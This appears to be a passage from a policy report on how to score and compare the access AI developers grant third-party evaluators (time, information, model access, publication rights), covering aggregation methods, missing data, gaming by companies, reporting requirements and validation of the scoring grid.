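In a weighted average, a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on any other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, one extra step of time makes up for losing one step of model access, but with the unequal weights above, it would take six. Time has only three steps above zero, so under the unequal weights no amount of extra time could make up for that loss.

An average also assumes that the value of an extra step doesn't depend on the other scores, which a companion report from the European Commission calls "preference independence". This assumption probably fails for access. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access, so an extra month should be worth more to someone who can see activations than to someone running a fixed set of questions through an API. A weighted average gives both people the same credit for the extra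 month.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which for four dimensions is (x₁x₂x₃x₄)^(1/4). It still lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but less easily when a score is very low. Raising the time score from 1 to 2 increases the overall score by 19%, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 11%. A zero on any dimension makes the overall score zero, so an unrestricted right to publish adds nothing to the score of the researcher on a public interface. The geometric mean also treats the steps on the grid as quantities, although they only give an order. Numbering the steps from 1 to 4 would remove that zero without changing the researcher's access.

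Both rules belong to a family called power means:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean has the same drawback as the average once the indicators are on a transformed scale, because one indicator can still substitute for another. Switching to the geometric mean therefore changes the terms of the trade but still allows it.

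If an arrangement is given its lowest score, a high score on one element can't make up for a low score on another. This suits questions that an evaluator can't answer if any one element is missing. For instance, no amount of model access can replace the logs for an evaluator asked whether agents misbehaved inside a company last spring. But the rule ignores any improvement that doesn't raise the lowest score. P could rise from 3, 1, 1, 1 to 3, 3, 3, 1 and still score 1. Comparing the next-lowest scores would break the tie between P and Q in Q's favour, since Q has only one score of 1 and P has three.

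Another non-compensatory approach compares two arrangements one dimension at a time and ignores the size of each gap. Q beats P on three of the four dimensions, but P wins by 0.6 to 0.4 under the unequal weights. With three or more arrangements, this method may give no ranking. Suppose A scores 3, 2, 1 on three dimensions, B scores 1, 3, 2 and C scores 2, 1, 3. B beats A on two dimensions, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. The OECD's handbook also includes a ranking problem that can't be solved.

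None of these rules is correct for every purpose, so someone has to choose. The OECD works with expert groups that advise on the variables and weights for its composite indices. Experts on access would probably disagree more than most, because a specialist in interpretability and an auditor of company practices need different things. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice from France's evaluation institute to establish first which decision the work will inform, and for whom. This would narrow the disagreement, because experts could then set weights for one decision, such as whether a model is safe to use inside the company, instead of for access in general.

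### A profile or a single number

The case for a single number is mostly practical. A minister or board member may read only one line about an audit, and a number lets them see that access has fallen since last year. Companies also respond to rankings, as the challenges to the transparency index showed. Readers who get five scores will often add them up anyway, which weights the scores equally. Equal weighting is also a choice, and an official total at least makes its weights public.

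A profile needs no weights and shows what is missing. An evaluator planning a follow-up needs to know that the last team lacked logs, and can't learn that from a total of 2.1. A profile also fits the finding from auditing experiments that the most useful access depends on the question.

But a profile gives a clear ranking only when one arrangement is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If the five dimensions were independent and there were no ties, this would happen for only 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6% of pairs. In practice, scores on the dimensions tend to rise together, which makes clear rankings more common, but P and Q would still have no clear ranking. Even Apollo does not clearly outrank the ordinary researcher, who is freer to publish. A profile also lets a developer advertise its best score and leave out the others.

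The better default is to publish the profile with a verdict on each question the evaluator was asked, which can be based on minimum scores. For example, an expert group might decide that checking a model's behaviour during internal use requires at least 2 for information and at least 2 for staff and questions, whatever the score for model access. The published terms of METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI meet those minimums, but the terms for the researcher on a public interface do not. This gives a minister a short answer without assuming that access to gradients can make up for a lack of logs. The minimums are still judgements, but people can dispute each one separately.

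### What to compare when comparing developers

Each arrangement should be scored separately, because developers don't give every evaluator the same terms. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for dictating terms that gave its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. Different terms can be reasonable when the assessors have different questions, but a single score for "access at OpenAI" would not describe them all.

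Developers often describe the access they give as a company, rather than separately for each arrangement. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs on testing o3, and that third-party assessors had early checkpoints and final launch candidates. It didn't say whether all five had both, or for how long. In a separate post, OpenAI wrote that it has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4. METR's GPT-4 test showed that having only early checkpoints can be a limitation as well as an advantage.

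If a scorer needs a single figure for each developer, the best score and the median can rank developers differently. Suppose developer X gives one evaluator model access that scores 3 and nine others access that scores 1, while developer Y gives all ten access that scores 2. X has the higher best score, 3 to 2, but Y has the higher median, 2 to 1. The best score is more relevant to whether any outsider could have found a hidden fault. The median is more relevant to whether a second team could check the first team's findings, which matters when the first team's evidence is secret.

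A third possibility is coverage, the share of important items that at least one outside evaluator received. It would reveal gaps, such as training data that no outsider had searched. But it would overstate what evaluators know collectively if one team had logs, another had activations, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from sharing their findings.

Comparisons also need to cover the same kind of risk and the same stage of a model's life. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. If the grid covers only release tests, a developer that gives generous access to finished models would score well, even though outsiders could still be unable to detect such problems. Scorers should also weigh the risk of the model itself, because deep access to a small, old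 model is worth less to the public than moderate access to the most capable system a company uses internally.

Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should always judge model outputs by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to get the best from each model. Similarly, when scoring access, scorers should apply identical conditions to every developer, while evaluators ask each developer for whatever access their question needs.

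### Missing cells and changing terms

The gap in the record of the GPT-5.6 Sol test is nearly the opposite of the gap for the Sonnet 4.5 test. METR's list of what OpenAI provided supports a 1 for information, a 1 for publication and, if the "railfree" version had fewer safeguards, a 2 for model access. But METR didn't give the number of days, and its list doesn't mention contact with staff.

Averaging only the three known scores gives 1.3. Treating the unknown scores as zero gives 0.8, which is certainly too low because METR must have had at least a day. Trying every possible value for the unknown scores gives averages from 1.0 to 2.0.

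The OECD's handbook describes more sophisticated methods, including multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and carries the uncertainty through to the result. These methods usually assume that the known data explain why values are missing. Access data may break that assumption, because a developer has more reason to publish good terms than bad ones. If scorers averaged only the known scores, a developer that gives 3 on two dimensions and hides the other two would get 3, even if both hidden scores were 0. Reporting a range of 1.5 to 3 is less convenient but doesn't reward secrecy. If a league table needs a single figure, the bottom of the range is better, because a developer can raise it by publishing its terms.

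Each score also needs a date and a status. Apollo's scores above are for *agreed* access. When the pilot ends, a scorer should add scores for *delivered* access and leave the original scores visible, and should do the same for any change before then. Comparing the two would show how far a developer kept its promises, which a single updated score would hide. A yearly average would also hide a suspension, since nine months at 3 and three months at 0 average 2.25.

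### Access that scores well and helps little

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to grant whatever access earns points most easily. Extending an ordinary API account from 19 to 60 business days takes almost no effort, but it raises the time score on the grid above from 1 to 3. That adds 0.4 to an equal-weighted average, the same as raising the information score from 1 to 3 by opening the company's internal records to a search. A company could also earn points by handing over thousands of irrelevant records, or by allowing fine-tuning of a model that nobody is worried about.

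The International Network's guidance warns that automating tests puts pressure on evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, even if it is only a stand-in for what they care about. Days are the easiest part of the grid to count, so they could likewise get more attention than they deserve.

A stricter rule shifts the incentive but doesn't remove it. If only the lowest score counts, a developer has no reason to improve the others. Detailed conditions are harder to exploit but take longer to write, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage gaming or limit innovation.

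Evaluators are the best protection here, because they know whether the access was useful. After each project, an evaluator could name the items that changed a conclusion, the items it never used, and the refused item it most wanted. Scorers would publish these answers beside the grid. If developers kept granting items that evaluators didn't use, the grid's designers would know which conditions to rewrite. Evaluators may describe poor access as adequate, since they rely on developers for future work. Collecting their answers under the same rules as the rest of the report, without letting the developer edit them, would reduce this problem.

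### What an evaluator's report has to state

Published guidance already recommends reporting much of what a scorer needs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says evaluators should state a test's purpose, method, exact model and settings, along with the limits on interpretation and any conflicts of interest. In its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI says reports on how well safeguards resist attack should describe the safeguard configuration, the elicitation strategy, the harness (the software that runs the model through a task) and the budget or effort allowed.

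METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports add useful precedents. METR (2025) separated its non-public evidence into existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions drew on these sources. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) rated the adequacy of the evidence separately. It also disclosed that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave some non-public evidence out of the report.

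To make the grid usable, a report would need to state:

- the questions the evaluator proposed, those the developer accepted and those the evaluator could answer;
- each model version, with its safeguards, system prompt, settings and test software;
- every item of access requested, with whether the developer granted or refused it and whether the evaluator used it;
- which evidence was non-public, and whether the evaluator saw original records or summaries;
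- the dates of the agreement, of first working access, of any suspension and of the end, with the number of people and hours;
- which employees the evaluator could speak to, who chose them and whether anyone monitored the conversations;
- the developer's rights to approve, delay or redact the text, and the number and general subject of any redactions;
- payments, free credits, other work for the developer and who selected the evaluator;
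- what the evaluator could not assess, and which missing access prevented it.

Most of this is safe to publish. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding dangerous datasets, methods of attack and test questions that could leak into training data, but the list above mostly covers the terms of a test, not its contents. A few entries could still reveal secrets; the name of a refused document, for example, might disclose an unannounced model. The guidance suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. A trusted body could score the full list and publish the result, giving its reasons in general terms.

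The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a template for evaluation reports, which the Canadian guidance recommends as an example. Expanding a template like this with fields for model access would probably make reports easier to compare than a new standard would, because evaluators could fill in the fields while the details were fresh.

### A plan for validating the grid

Designers should start with a practice round in which scorers who did not help write the grid apply it to a few arrangements. The designers would then rewrite any conditions that confused the scorers. They should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, as the International Network advises evaluators to do when they refine a test. They should then freeze the conditions before the real trial.

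At least two people would independently score the same 30 or more arrangements, using the same documents. Few real arrangements reach the top steps, so the designers should add fictional contracts that do, to test whether scorers can recognise those steps. The results should include weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between scorers, for every dimension.

**Evaluators and developers.** The evaluator and the developer would each score the same arrangement before seeing the other's answers. A disagreement might mean that one side lacks information or is flattering itself. If neither side tended to score higher, and they disagreed about ten arrangements, one side would give the higher score in at least nine only about 2% of the time. A third person could then read the access agreements to see which side was more accurate. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI would be a good test case, because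 both have publicly described the same arrangement.

The same scorers would rescore the same documents in a different order after a fixed interval of, say, eight weeks. Any change in a score would come from the scorer, because the evidence would be identical. In a separate exercise, scorers could then review updated documents to see how much the arrangements had changed.

If the scores are valid, evaluators with low scores should report that they couldn't answer a larger share of their planned questions. The comparison uses shares because an ambitious evaluator will list more gaps than one who asked for little. Someone who hasn't seen the scores would read the evaluators' reports and assign each stated gap to a dimension. Missing logs, for example, would count under information. Evaluators can't list problems they never suspected, so randomised studies with planted faults would still be needed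 to show that higher scores lead to more discoveries.

Apollo's two planned reports will allow an early check of this kind, because they will include the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Apollo scores 2 for information on the grid. If it reports that missing records prevented it from judging most of the four claims, the condition for a 2 is too generous, and the designers should specify how much of the relevant training and internal use the records must cover.
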